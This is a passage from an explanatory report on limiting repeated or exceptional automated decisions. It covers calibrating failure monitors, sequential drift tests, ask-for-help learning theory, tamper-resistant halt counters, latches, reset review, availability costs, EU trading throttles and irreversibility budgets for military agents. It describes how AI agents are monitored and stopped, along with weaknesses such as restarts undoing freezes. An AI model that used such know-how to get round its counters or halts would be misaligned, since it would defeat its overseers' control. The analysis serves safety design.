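where N is the number of recorded failures and D measures how much failures in service differ from those in the trials, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. With 49 recorded failures and no such difference, the bound is 7 percent. To promise 5 percent in total, the engineers need at least about twenty failures. With fewer, the only way to keep the promise is to raise the alarm every time.

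The bound holds no matter how poor the anomaly score is, because a poor score only causes more false alarms. The score was good in the simulation, where Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with a total tolerance of 5 percent. At a tolerance of 10 percent, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80 percent of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

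The weak point is D, which is zero if the trials use the same controller and the same mix of conditions as the real service. In general, nobody can put a tight limit on it without further assumptions. The calibration therefore suits a change that engineers can foresee. Sinha and colleagues describe an aircraft that learned from images of American runways and will now fly in Europe, where its operator can run some trials first. The calibration offers much less protection against a condition that nobody thought to try.

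The guarantee also covers only the first failure in each run. That is enough for the taxiing aircraft, which brakes at the first alarm and cannot resume by itself. A system with a cap of twenty keeps running after the first alarm, and the guarantee does not limit how many later failures its detector will miss.

Many developers do not have twenty recorded failures, so much of the later work on robots calibrates on successful runs, which are plentiful, and limits false alarms instead of misses. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that without failure data or assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions, no calibration can guarantee that the monitor detects failures. An operator who sets a cap using such a monitor can therefore predict how often the system will halt needlessly, but not how many exceptional decisions will go uncounted.

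Schirmer and colleagues use labelled examples to calibrate a monitor for language models against either kind of error. They distinguish a guarantee that holds on average over many possible calibration sets from one that holds with high confidence for the set actually used. An operator who calibrates once has more reason to want the second, which needs a stricter threshold and usually more data. Their monitor, which applies a single threshold to a score, flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than more elaborate methods did.

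Changing conditions remain a problem for all of these methods. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and different operators can make a calibrated threshold's actual error rates differ from the expected ones. The false-alarm guarantee in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) holds only approximately on new tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates its detector on deliberately altered scenes as well as normal ones. This improved detection in simulation and on real robots but did not restore the formal guarantee, and performance may still fall under changes unlike those in the altered scenes.

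### Checking the same stream repeatedly

An operator who wants to know whether exceptional decisions have become more common will usually check more than once, and each check could produce a false alarm. Five independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 23 percent of the time. Repeated checks of one growing record overlap, so the increase is smaller but still large. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) reports a simulation in which each trial tested a fair coin for bias at five points during 200 tosses. The ordinary test gave a false alarm in 16.5 percent of trials, instead of the intended 5 percent.

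Checking for change after every observation can cause frequent false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, examined a common way of monitoring the language models that companies use to grade other models' work, which is to repeat a standard test on recent data whenever a new result arrives. On streams in which nothing had changed, this method raised a false alarm 75 percent of the time.

Sequential tests correct this by treating evidence as a gambler's winnings. Suppose a detector normally marks 1 percent of decisions, including false alarms, and the operator fears the rate has risen to 2 percent. The gambler starts with $1 and bets everything on each decision. The money doubles when the detector marks the decision and shrinks by about 1 percent when it does not. If the rate is still 1 percent, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average.

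*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) bases continuous monitoring on Ville's inequality, which here limits the chance that the money ever reaches $20 to one in twenty. The operator can therefore check after every decision, for as long as the system runs, and the total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5 percent. If the rate has risen to 2 percent, the gambler reaches $20 after about 800 decisions on average, which takes about two hours at 10,000 decisions a day.

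A halt triggered at $20 would suit an operator who wants to detect trouble, and it avoids the daily stoppages of a cap of 20. It does not limit accumulated harm, because the system may go on taking exceptional decisions indefinitely as long as the rate stays at 1 percent.

The test also depends on which alternative rate the gambler bets on. If the rate rises only to 1.3 percent, the gambler who bet on 2 percent tends to lose money and may never raise the alarm. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns of this problem in live monitoring. Tests that adjust their bets to past results are less prone to it.

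A rising count may also mean that the detector has changed, which can happen when it is a language model that its supplier updates without notice. Li's method has the current model regularly re-grade a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. If the model's grades move away from the human labels, the model must have changed, because the examples have not. In all 60 runs with a silent change of version, the method correctly identified the grader as the source of the change. An operator could keep a similar set of past decisions and run it through the detector before concluding that the system had become more dangerous.

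Testing for actual errors is harder than testing for marked decisions because the right answers often arrive late or never. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) derives a sequential test that uses the model's uncertainty in place of the right answers. This allows continuous checking, but the test can miss mistakes the model makes confidently.

### Learners that may ask for help a limited number of times

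Learning theorists have studied the closely related question of how often a system must ask for help to avoid serious mistakes. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a strict version. A learner receives a series of questions, possibly chosen by an opponent. It must either answer each one accurately or say "I don't know", in which case it is given the answer. A single wrong answer counts as failure. The learner succeeds if it keeps the chance of failure below a chosen level and the number of "I don't know" replies below a fixed bound.

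In one example, a bar has ten regulars, one who starts fights and another who prevents them. The learner must predict whether a given group will fight without being told who these two are, which leaves 90 possible pairs. If all the remaining pairs imply the same prediction, the learner can safely answer. If they disagree, it says "I don't know" and sees the outcome, which rules out at least one pair. It therefore says "I don't know" at most 89 times, whereas a learner that memorised each group separately might say it for all 1,024 possible groups.

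This limit is the closest theory comes to a justified cap on exceptional decisions, because it follows from what the learner still has to learn. But it can be very large. For some simple rules that combine n yes-or-no conditions, a learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that may never be wrong can need a number of questions that grows like 2^(n/2). With 40 conditions, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second can need on the order of a million questions.

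The accuracy guarantee also requires the truth to be among the possibilities the learner considers. If two regulars start fights, the learner may rule out the wrong pairs and then confidently give wrong answers. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* calls this requirement a major limitation and studies a version of KWIK learning that relaxes it.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow some mistakes but treat the worst as irreparable. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The agent tries to keep the product of these chances close to the mentor's. The theory assumes throughout that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one.

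Even with that assumption, the first result is negative. If the share of steps on which the agent asks for advice falls towards zero, the agent is almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions. Advice about one region reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in every region it has not asked about. Because neighbouring regions are similar, each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks add up. The result applies to a fixed cap on questions if the agent carries on alone after reaching the cap. Halting at that point changes the outcome, because the system stops working instead of guessing.

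The positive result also assumes that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that is learnable in principle. The agent then follows what it has learned in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. As the number of steps grows, both its extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which it asks shrink towards zero.

How fast they shrink depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the upper bound on questions is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and the upper bound on extra risk is T^(−1/(2n+1)). Over 10,000 steps with one dimension, that is about 2,200 questions and a risk factor of 0.05. With ten dimensions, it is about 8,000 questions and a factor of 0.65, and halving that factor would take about two million times as many steps. A camera image or a company's computer network may need far more than ten dimensions.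 An actual agent may do much better than these bounds, but they are too loose for an operator to use in setting a cap.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do useful work in a world where some actions are irreversible and nobody can restart the agent. As the number of dimensions grows, its bounds worsen in much the same way.

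Both results assume that a sound mentor is available whenever the agent asks, and that the agent can measure how far its situation is from those it has already asked about. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this measurement is far from trivial. An external detector performs the same task. If the agent mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, it will not ask for help, and a cap that relies on the same measure will not count the decision.

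## How an automatic halt is built and what it costs in availability

Once the count reaches the cap, a mechanism has to stop the system, bring it into a safe state and hold it there until a person resets it. The system keeps running past its cap if any part of this mechanism fails to act, and sits idle unnecessarily if a part acts without cause.

### From the counter to the reset

For the software agent that may make 20 bulk deletions a day in a company's customer database, the counter should be a separate program that the agent cannot edit or restart, and every deletion should have to pass through it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety templates for a British defence research agency, warn that a monitor can fail together with the component it watches if both rely on similar input. A counter that reads the agent's own log has this weakness because it misses any deletion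 the log omits, so the database's record of deletions is a better source.

The counter also needs a way to stop the agent that works even if the counter crashes, when it could not send a "stop" message. Many industrial safety circuits solve this problem by tripping, which means triggering the halt, when a current stops flowing. If the current holds a fuel valve open, a power cut or a severed wire closes the valve just as a deliberate trip does. In software, the counter can renew a permit every few seconds, and the database accepts deletions only while the permit is valid. If the counter crashes, the permit expires and the database rejects the agent's deletions.

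Some faults can still prevent the halt. PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for oil refiners, describes circuits in which a short-circuited switch keeps the current flowing when it should cut it off. A database that kept accepting expired permits would fail in the same way.

Someone also has to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as lost contact. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that connects language models to their tools, notes that a user cannot tell whether a silent model is still reasoning or the service that runs it has failed. A single timer therefore misfires on models that reason silently, and a limit of about 30 seconds suits only models that do not. The study favors separate limits for the first output and for later gaps, with longer limits for slow models, and it counts heartbeats (signals that the connection is alive) as activity. With these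 limits, three to five minutes may pass before the software first tries to restore a dead connection. That delay is harmless if the agent's permit has already lapsed, because the agent cannot delete anything in the meantime.

The halt must then leave the system in a safe state. For this agent, that means the database has finished or undone the current deletion and blocks the next one. Cutting the agent off in the middle of a deletion could remove a customer's account but not its unpaid invoices.

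A latch keeps the halt in force after its cause has gone. Without one, an agent that crashed and restarted might get a fresh allowance. In *AESP* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that handle money, a freeze survives restarts, blocks every new action, and rejects all the agent's pending requests for approval. If those requests stayed open, a manager could later approve something the agent had proposed before the freeze.

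Ruan and Zhang (2026) show how a restart can undo a latch in *AgentCity*, a design for markets in which agents with different owners work together. A local program enforces each freeze quickly, while a blockchain, a shared ledger, keeps the permanent record. If the local program restarts, it loses its list of frozen agents, so it must reload every freeze from the ledger before it routes any more work. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the guarantee depends on an operator having built this step correctly.

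A latch also prevents a system from switching rapidly on and off at the edge of its permitted conditions. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a ship that steers itself only where the channel is wide enough, so it may repeatedly hand control to its crew where the width varies. The guidance suggests treating a system near such a boundary as outside it for a minimum period. A latch is stricter, because the system stays halted until a person resets it, even if conditions improve.

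The person who approves a reset should be identifiable. In AgentCity, a reviewer signs each reset with a personal cryptographic key, cannot have ties to an agent in the same mission, and cannot be the only approver of more than two resets in a row. The reviewer works from a sealed snapshot of the agent's full context, tool calls, messages and partial output at the moment of the freeze, and can dismiss the freeze as a false positive, amend the task, give it to another agent or end the mission. An explanation budget would benefit from such a snapshot because the explanation would not depend on what the agent reports afterwards.

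AgentCity also has a cap, which triggers an emergency stop after three freezes within 20 minutes. Ruan and Zhang point out that an attacker could halt any mission by provoking three plausible anomalies in 19 minutes. They propose allowing up to six freezes for agents with good reputations, not counting dismissed freezes, and doubling the window after each emergency stop that a person clears. The doubling seems to help the attacker, who would then have 40 minutes to provoke the same number of freezes. Ruan and Zhang had not yet tested these measures.

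### Systems that can stop and systems that must keep working

A database agent can stop safely, and so can an aircraft taxiing on a runway, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can respond to a fault by stopping, and fail-operational if it must keep working. Halting the autonomous controller of an aircraft in flight means switching to a fallback that can fly and land it.

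Hawkins and colleagues give examples between these extremes. A submersible that has sunk too deep should rise. A satellite that has lost contact with the ground goes into a safe mode, in which it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the Earth and listens for commands. A self-driving car cannot change extreme weather, so its designers must decide in advance what it should do in such conditions.

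Handing control to a person is the safest response to some changes and an unsafe response to others, according to the University of York's *Defining safe system response to changes*, which lists its practical guidance on the matter as "To be determined". One difficulty is time. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver can need about 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an autonomous car. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels nearly a kilometre in that time, so it needs a fallback that can drive at least that far.

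Even a vehicle that can stop should not always stop in the same way. Autoware's *Fail-safe*, part of the documentation for an open-source self-driving system, lists three manoeuvres: a comfortable stop, in which the vehicle brakes at a rate its passengers can tolerate; an emergency stop, in which it brakes as hard as it can; and pulling over, in which it moves to the side of the road before stopping. When Autoware detects an abnormality, a gate replaces the normal driving commands with those for the chosen manoeuvre. By default, a comfortable stop can turn into an emergency stop but not the reverse. The system records a manoeuvre as successful only when the vehicle is in a safe condition, and it generally tries another if the first fails.

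Reaching the cap rarely justifies emergency braking, because the decision that reached it is already over. Pulling over would usually be better, since a sudden stop can itself cause a collision. Autoware's interface lets other software request a manoeuvre, so a counter could request one when the cap is reached. The interface also lets software cancel a request made under a given user name, so the operator would have to add a latch to ensure that only an authorised person could withdraw the counter's request.

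A manoeuvre helps only if the system has somewhere safe to go, so designers require that a safe state remain reachable at all times. This means checking before each decision that the system could still reach one afterwards. A drone, for instance, must turn round while its battery can still carry it home. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly want a monitor to detect when the system may be about to leave its permitted operating region and to act in time to bring it back.

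A system can use up its allowance somewhere unsafe to stop. Suppose a delivery robot must cross a dual carriageway with a traffic island in the middle, and each half counts as an unplanned crossing. If the robot sets out with one crossing left, it will have to stop on the island. The counter should block the first half unless at least two crossings remain. In general, it should allow a decision only if enough allowance would be left to reach a safe state from wherever that decision may lead.

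### Simple checkers

A runtime checker is a program that watches a system while it works and steps in when the system breaks a rule. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the watched component to use machine learning, but they keep it out of their checkers because they need more confidence in the checker than in the component, and engineers have established ways to test and verify conventional software. A checker could be as basic as a light sensor that signals a drone's controller when it is too dark to fly. Another might compare a vehicle's speed with a limit.

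A cap's counter is simpler still, because it only adds and compares. But if a learned detector decides which decisions to count, the mechanism as a whole is not that simple. Simple rules can also be crude. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that an overly sensitive checker can constrain the system enough to make it less effective, and can even make the wider system less safe.

### Voting among several channels

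Even a simple checker can break, so designers often install several copies, called channels, and set how many must vote to trip. Suppose a single channel has a 1 percent chance of missing a real demand, meaning it fails to trip when the count reaches the cap. It also has a 2 percent chance each month of a false trip, which is a halt with no real demand. A false trip is a fault in the halt mechanism, unlike a false alarm, which is a mistake about one decision.

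In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can trip the system alone. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), a note from a safety consultancy, illustrates this with two switches in series, either of which can break the circuit. The system misses a demand only if both channels fail. With a 1 percent chance of failure for each channel, the chance of a miss is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. But either channel can cause a false trip, so the chance of a false trip rises from 2 percent for a single channel to 1 − 0.98², or 3.96 percent.

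If both channels must agree before the system trips, the chance of a false trip falls to 0.04 percent, but the chance of missing a demand almost doubles, to 1.99 percent. With three channels and a majority vote, the system errs only if at least two channels fail in the same way. The chance of a missed demand is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent, and the same calculation with 0.02 gives about 0.12 percent for a false trip. Two-out-of-three voting is therefore better than a single channel in both respects, which helps explain why it is common in the process industry, as *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020) notes. PTQ's illustrative figures show the same ranking. One-out-of-two voting is still better at catching real demands, and two-out-of-two is better at avoiding false trips.

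The choice depends on what a false trip would do. A database agent would lose some working time, so one-out-of-two may be acceptable. On an aircraft in flight, a false trip would switch off a working controller, so a majority vote makes more sense.

All these figures assume that the channels fail independently. Engineers usually allow for common causes by assuming that a fixed share of failures, called beta, affects every channel at once. The table shows the results when beta is a tenth.

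| Arrangement | Missed demand, independent | False trip, independent | Missed demand, one-tenth shared | False trip, one-tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| One-out-of-two | 0.01% | 3.96% | 0.11% | 3.8% |
| Two-out-of-two | 1.99% | 0.04% | 1.9% | 0.23% |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.30% |

One-out-of-two voting is now eleven times more likely to miss a demand, and it has lost most of its advantage over two-out-of-three voting. Adding channels cannot bring the chance of a miss below 0.1 percent, because a shared failure defeats them all.

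Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* lists the loss of common utilities, the environment and human error among the causes of false trips. A circuit that trips when it loses power is especially vulnerable, since one failed supply can trip all its channels. In a cap, the most serious shared cause is probably the detector, because three counters that read its output will all miss whatever it misses.

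### How the safety standards treat false trips

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industry. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains that IEC 61511 requires designers to state the highest acceptable rate of false trips for each safety function. Ye finds that engineers often ignore this requirement because they are preoccupied with failures to trip when needed. Neither standard gives a formula for calculating the rate of false trips, and IEC 61508 classes a fault that causes one as a "safe failure".

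Ye argues that false trips also reduce safety, because operators who lose trust in a safety function may bypass it and every unnecessary restart is another chance for human error. Ye does not measure either effect, but both would apply to a cap. For example, an operator tired of needless halts could raise the limit or approve every reset without reviewing it.

Ye supplies the missing formulas. If each channel trips falsely at a rate λ, a one-out-of-two system does so at 2λ. For two-out-of-three the rate is

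6(1 − β)²λ² × T + βλ

where β is the shared fraction of failures and T is the average repair time. The first term covers a second channel failing before anyone has repaired the first, and the second term covers shared failures. Suppose each channel trips falsely once in ten years, repairs take a day, and β is 10 percent. A one-out-of-two system then trips falsely about once in five years, and a two-out-of-three system about once in a hundred. Almost 99 percent of the latter's false trips come from shared causes, so the operator would gain more from separate power supplies than from faster repairs.

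### The price in availability

Halts that follow the rules cost far more running time than faults in the halt mechanism. A system with a cap goes through a repeating cycle. It runs until it reaches the cap, then waits until someone has reviewed its decisions and reset it. Over many cycles, the share of time it spends running is

availability = running time / (running time + review time)

where both times are averages. The detector that wrongly marked 1 percent of ordinary decisions used up a cap of 20 in about 4.4 hours. If review takes 2 hours, availability is 4.4/6.4, or 69 percent. This assumes that the count returns to zero only at a reset, and that no fallback does any work during the halt. The system halts almost four times a day, so a 2 percent monthly chance of a false trip hardly matters by comparison.

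The running time equals the cap K divided by the number of decisions counted per running hour, c. With a review time of W hours, the formula becomes

availability = K / (K + cW)

An operator can therefore improve availability by raising K, lowering c with a better detector, or shortening W.

| Case | Running time | Review time | Availability | Real exceptions counted before each halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
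| Cap of 20, 1% false alarms | 4.4 hours | 2 hours | 69% | 1.7 |
| Cap of 40 | 8.8 hours | 2 hours | 82% | 3.3 |
| Review in half the time | 4.4 hours | 1 hour | 82% | 1.7 |
| 0.5% false alarms | 8.1 hours | 2 hours | 80% | 3.1 |
| 0.1% false alarms | 25 hours | 2 hours | 93% | 9.5 |
| 0.1% false alarms, cap of 4 | 5.1 hours | 2 hours | 72% | 1.9 |

Doubling the cap and halving the review time have the same effect on availability, but doubling the cap also lets twice as many real exceptions through before anyone looks at them. Halving the review time leaves that number unchanged, provided the reviewer still does the job properly.

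If the cap stays at 20, a better detector also lets more real exceptions through. With false alarms at 0.1 percent, the system would make nine or ten real exceptions before halting, rather than one or two. The operator could instead lower the cap to 4. Availability would then be slightly better than with the original detector and cap, and nearly half the decisions the reviewer sees would be real exceptions, up from about one in twelve.

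Review time includes waiting for a reviewer. Suppose each review still takes two hours, but reviewers work only from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. A system that halts in the evening waits until 9 a.m. for its review and restarts at 11 a.m. It runs until about 3:25 p.m., restarts after a second review at about 5:25 p.m., and runs until nearly 10 p.m. The system therefore runs for 8.8 hours a day, an availability of 37 percent.

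Availability can be even lower when systems share a reviewer. One review post, staffed round the clock in shifts, could complete twelve two-hour reviews a day. Each review allows 4.4 hours of running, for a daily total of about 53 hours. If ten systems depend on that post, their average availability cannot exceed 22 percent, however the operator arranges the queue.

A simpler fallback controller can recover some of the output lost during a halt. If it can do half the normal work, the system that is available 69 percent of the time delivers about 84 percent of its normal output. This is a reason to design halts that block only exceptional decisions and let routine work continue.

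### When nobody answers

A few unanswered halts can cause more downtime than all the others combined. If one halt in twenty waits 72 hours for review and the rest wait 2, the average review time rises from 2 hours to 5.5 and availability falls from 69 to 44 percent.

A timer that restored the allowance when nobody responded would turn the cap into a slow rate limit. With a cap of 20 and a 72-hour timer, it would let through about 2,300 counted decisions a year.

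AgentCity's most severe freeze stops the whole system. An automatic watchdog monitors the human reviewers and raises an alert if one of them approves more than 95 percent of cases, approves more than 20 in a row, or weakens more than three safety settings within 30 days. Repeated alerts about the same reviewer trigger the freeze, and all the other reviewers must sign to lift it. This guards against a reviewer who approves every request, but one colleague on holiday or with a lost key can prolong the halt. With seven reviewers, six must sign. If each has a 95 percent chance of responding within three days, about one freeze in four will not be lifted in that time.

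Ruan and Zhang therefore set a default limit of 72 hours. After that, the system still blocks new missions, and missions already running may finish their current step but not begin another. Nothing can then proceed until the reviewers act, so the limit allows an orderly finish but the halt can still be indefinite, even though Ruan and Zhang present the limit as a way to prevent that. This is safer than an automatic reset, but it does little for availability.

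They may also underestimate how often the watchdog would raise a false alert. For a reviewer who approves 85 percent of cases, they put the chance of a false alert in 30 days at about 4 percent, but that is the chance that 20 particular decisions are all approvals. A reviewer who decides 100 cases in that time could start a run of 20 approvals at many points, so the chance of at least one such run is about 40 percent.

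Elsewhere, the design lets a designated senior reviewer act alone when too few colleagues are available, and doing so triggers an audit after the mission. A cap could use a similar arrangement, as long as the reviewer must also examine the account before restoring the allowance.

Whatever the rule, the system must be able to stay in its safe state for the whole wait. A satellite in safe mode can stay there for a long time because it keeps its solar panels turned to the sun. A delivery robot parked on a pavement with twelve hours of battery left would lose its lights and cameras long before a 72-hour limit expired.

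## Laws and proposals that limit repeated automated decisions

Most operators can choose their own cap or do without one, but the European Union requires one for algorithmic trading, in which software decides at least one detail of an order, such as its price, timing or size. Under Article 15(3) of the European Commission's 2017 regulation, firms must control how many times their software applies a trading strategy. After a preset number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch off automatically and stay off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. The United Kingdom kept the rule when it left the Union.

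This execution throttle halts the system when a count reaches a limit, and a human must reset it, but the count includes ordinary executions as well as exceptional ones. This makes it simple to build, because the firm doesn't need a way to detect danger. It helps when software is stuck in a loop and keeps sending orders that each look normal. It doesn't help against a single disastrous order, which adds only one to the count.

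### Who sets the number

The regulation lets each firm choose the number. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, says in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that a firm's trading, risk-management and compliance staff should set such limits together, with technical support. Traders know what the business needs, but they also lose the most when a limit interrupts trading.

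The regulation also does not specify the period over which a throttle counts executions. Suppose a strategy normally runs 200 times a day and its throttle is set at 1,000. If the count never resets, the throttle halts a healthy system every five days. If the count resets every second, the throttle does not stop a fault that sends 900 orders a second.

The count also depends on what the firm calls a strategy. ESMA reports that firms may group many instruments and trading venues into one strategy or claim to have thousands of strategies. ESMA raises this as a problem for testing and supervision, but it also affects the throttle. A firm that divides one strategy into 1,000, each with a limit of 50, could make 50,000 executions before the last one stops. ESMA now defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective and results in observable trading behaviour, which should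 make such a division harder to defend.

### How the throttle fits with the other controls

The same article requires price limits, maximum order sizes and values, a limit on messages to the market, and limits on the firm's total exposure, each of which guards against a different fault. Suppose a strategy buys €20,000 of shares (500 at €40) whenever a certain signal appears. The firm sets a maximum order value of €100,000, a throttle of 50 executions and an exposure limit of €1.5 million.

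If a fault makes the strategy repeat endlessly, every order passes the check on order value, but the throttle stops the system after 50 orders, when it has bought €1 million of shares. Without the throttle, the exposure limit would block the 76th order. If the fault instead adds three zeros to the number of shares, the first order is worth €20 million and the maximum order value blocks it. The throttle alone would allow 50 such orders.

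Speed is the main reason to make the throttle automatic. The regulation also requires staff to monitor trading in real time and alerts to appear within five seconds of an event. At 100 orders a second, a faulty strategy could send 500 orders before the alert appeared, while a throttle of 50 orders would stop it in half a second.

Orders the system has already sent stay open after it is switched off, and other traders may still accept them. Article 12 requires the firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also be able to shut the system down without disrupting the market, and must have another way to manage the remaining orders and holdings. These two requirements correspond to a cap's safe state and fallback. Exchanges also have their own halts, which stop trading for everyone, not just the firm at fault.

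The European Commission's rules let a firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk-management function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. Re-enabling a system after the throttle has stopped it is easier. Article 15(3) requires only that a designated member of staff do so. That person might be the trader who runs the strategy, and no one has to find out why the limit was reached.

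### How firms apply the controls

In 2024, after a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed how firms used these controls. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but ESMA described how firms set and governed them as "often divergent and not always robust".

Its briefing asks for stricter practice. A trader should not be able to override a hard limit, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed how it set that limit. A trader should also not be able to avoid the limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. When software splits a large order, the firm should check the size of each piece and the running total against the original order. These checks guard against loops like the one behind the losses of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, in 2012.

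A firm may leave out the throttle if its strategies do not involve preset repeated execution or if other controls achieve the same purpose, but it must justify the omission in its annual self-assessment. The exposure limit in the example would be a poor substitute for the throttle because it would stop the loop only after another €500,000 of purchases.

ESMA also expects firms to have written procedures for what staff do after a throttle stops a system. A firm could use these procedures to turn its throttle into an explanation budget, but in the briefing ESMA leaves that choice to the firm and asks only that the response be proportionate to the possible disruption.

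The briefing may weaken one part of the rule. The regulation requires the firm to disable the trading system, but the briefing groups the throttle with "hard blocks", which it describes as preventing the transmission of an individual order. If a firm's software only refused the 51st order, the strategy would stay on and could keep generating orders without anyone having to re-enable it. Only the regulation is binding, so a firm that followed just the briefing's looser description would risk breaking the law.

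### The AI Act's power to interrupt

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or stop them, for example with a stop button that brings the system to a safe state. It does not require them to do either after a set number of decisions. Recruitment software could reject 10,000 applicants in a row and still comply, provided a suitable person was able to stop it.

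Article 14 of the EU AI Act provides for a kill switch but does not require a cap on exceptional decisions. A developer could add a cap as one way to make oversight effective.

Article 14 also does not bind anyone yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the EU's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, also according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The date for systems built into products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

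The two laws currently cover different kinds of software. ESMA notes that the AI Act does not class AI-based trading as high-risk, although the EU reviews the list every year. European law therefore requires a count of repeated decisions for trading software, where a loop can lose millions in seconds, but will require only that people be able to intervene in software that decides who gets a job interview.

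### Scoring irreversible actions

In Sahoo's irreversibility budget for military AI agents, each action adds a score to a running total based on how irreversible its consequences are. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The score should also reflect how many people or things the action affects and how urgently someone would have to reverse it.

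The agent's developers build the scoring and the counter. The agency that buys the system checks that the scores are accurate and that nothing can bypass the limit. The commander sets the limit for each mission and decides whether to restore it. The agent must show its planned actions and their expected total in advance, so the commander can step in before the total nears the limit.

Suppose the commander allows 5 units. With invented scores for the intermediate actions, a mission might go as follows.

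| Action | Score | Running total | Allowance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a map | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Moves closer and reveals its position | 0.3 | 0.3 | 94% |
| Jams a radio link | 0.6 | 0.9 | 82% |
| Sends a target's position to another unit | 0.8 | 1.7 | 66% |
| Transmits a weapons-release authorisation | 1.0 | 2.7 | 46% |

Sahoo's score for the quality of human control can never exceed the share of the allowance left. When the score drops below 0.6, it triggers a review, limits the agent to reversible actions and freezes its budget. The agent in the table has 2.3 of its 5 units left, or 46%, so it can already no longer use them. Under the budget rule alone, it could continue until it reached 5 and had to pause for re-authorisation.

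These two rules make the stated limit misleading. The restriction begins once the agent has used more than 2 of its 5 units, and no action can score more than 1, so the total can never pass 3 and the agent would never reach the pause at 5. A commander who wanted to allow five weapons releases would have to set the limit at 10.

In Sahoo's example mission, an allowance is also restored with no record of who restored it. After 28 minutes, 71 percent of the allowance remains. By minute 45, the overall control score is back to 0.86, which is possible only if at least 86 percent remains. The running total of what has been used cannot fall by itself, so someone must have restored or enlarged the allowance, yet Sahoo describes only a routine checkpoint. The mission is invented, and this may be an error in the numbers, but in a real system it would be a reset without a recorded decision.

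### Whether the scores can be added

A running total makes sense only if two actions scoring 0.5 are together as serious as one scoring 1. A scale that only ranks actions by how hard they are to undo does not guarantee this. In the example, four movements at 0.3 each use 1.2 units, more than the 1 unit used by a weapons release. A second assessor could rank every action in the same order but square the scores. The four movements would then use 0.09 each, or 0.36 in total, while a weapons release would still use 1. The two assessors would therefore disagree about which plan uses more of the allowance.

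Capping the score at 1 makes it hard to distinguish between the most dangerous actions. Firing at an empty vehicle and firing at a crowded building are both irreversible. If the first scores 1, the second cannot score higher, however many people are inside.

Adding up scores for individual actions can also understate their combined effect. If there are two copies of a file, deleting either one is reversible as long as the other remains. A scorer that judges each deletion separately gives both a 0, so the total is still 0 after both copies are gone. Sahoo introduced the budget because small, individually authorised steps can add up to something irreversible. A fixed score for each type of action does not capture this, since the score for the second deletion has to depend on the first.

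Adding the scores would be sounder if each one estimated an expected loss in a common unit, given everything the agent had already done. Expected losses can be added, and Chen's tolls for software agents are based on that kind of estimate. For a weapon, however, the unit would have to put deaths and damaged equipment on the same scale, which many people would reject. A simpler safeguard is to count weapons releases separately, so that an agent cannot gain another release by moving less.

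Sahoo acknowledges that all the measures in the framework need to be calibrated against evidence, and that an enemy could exploit them. With the scores above, decoys that caused a drone to move seven times would use 2.1 units and push it into restricted mode without a shot being fired. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them within approved ranges. That would make such an attack harder to plan, but the decoys would still use up the allowance.

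### Limits on autonomous weapons

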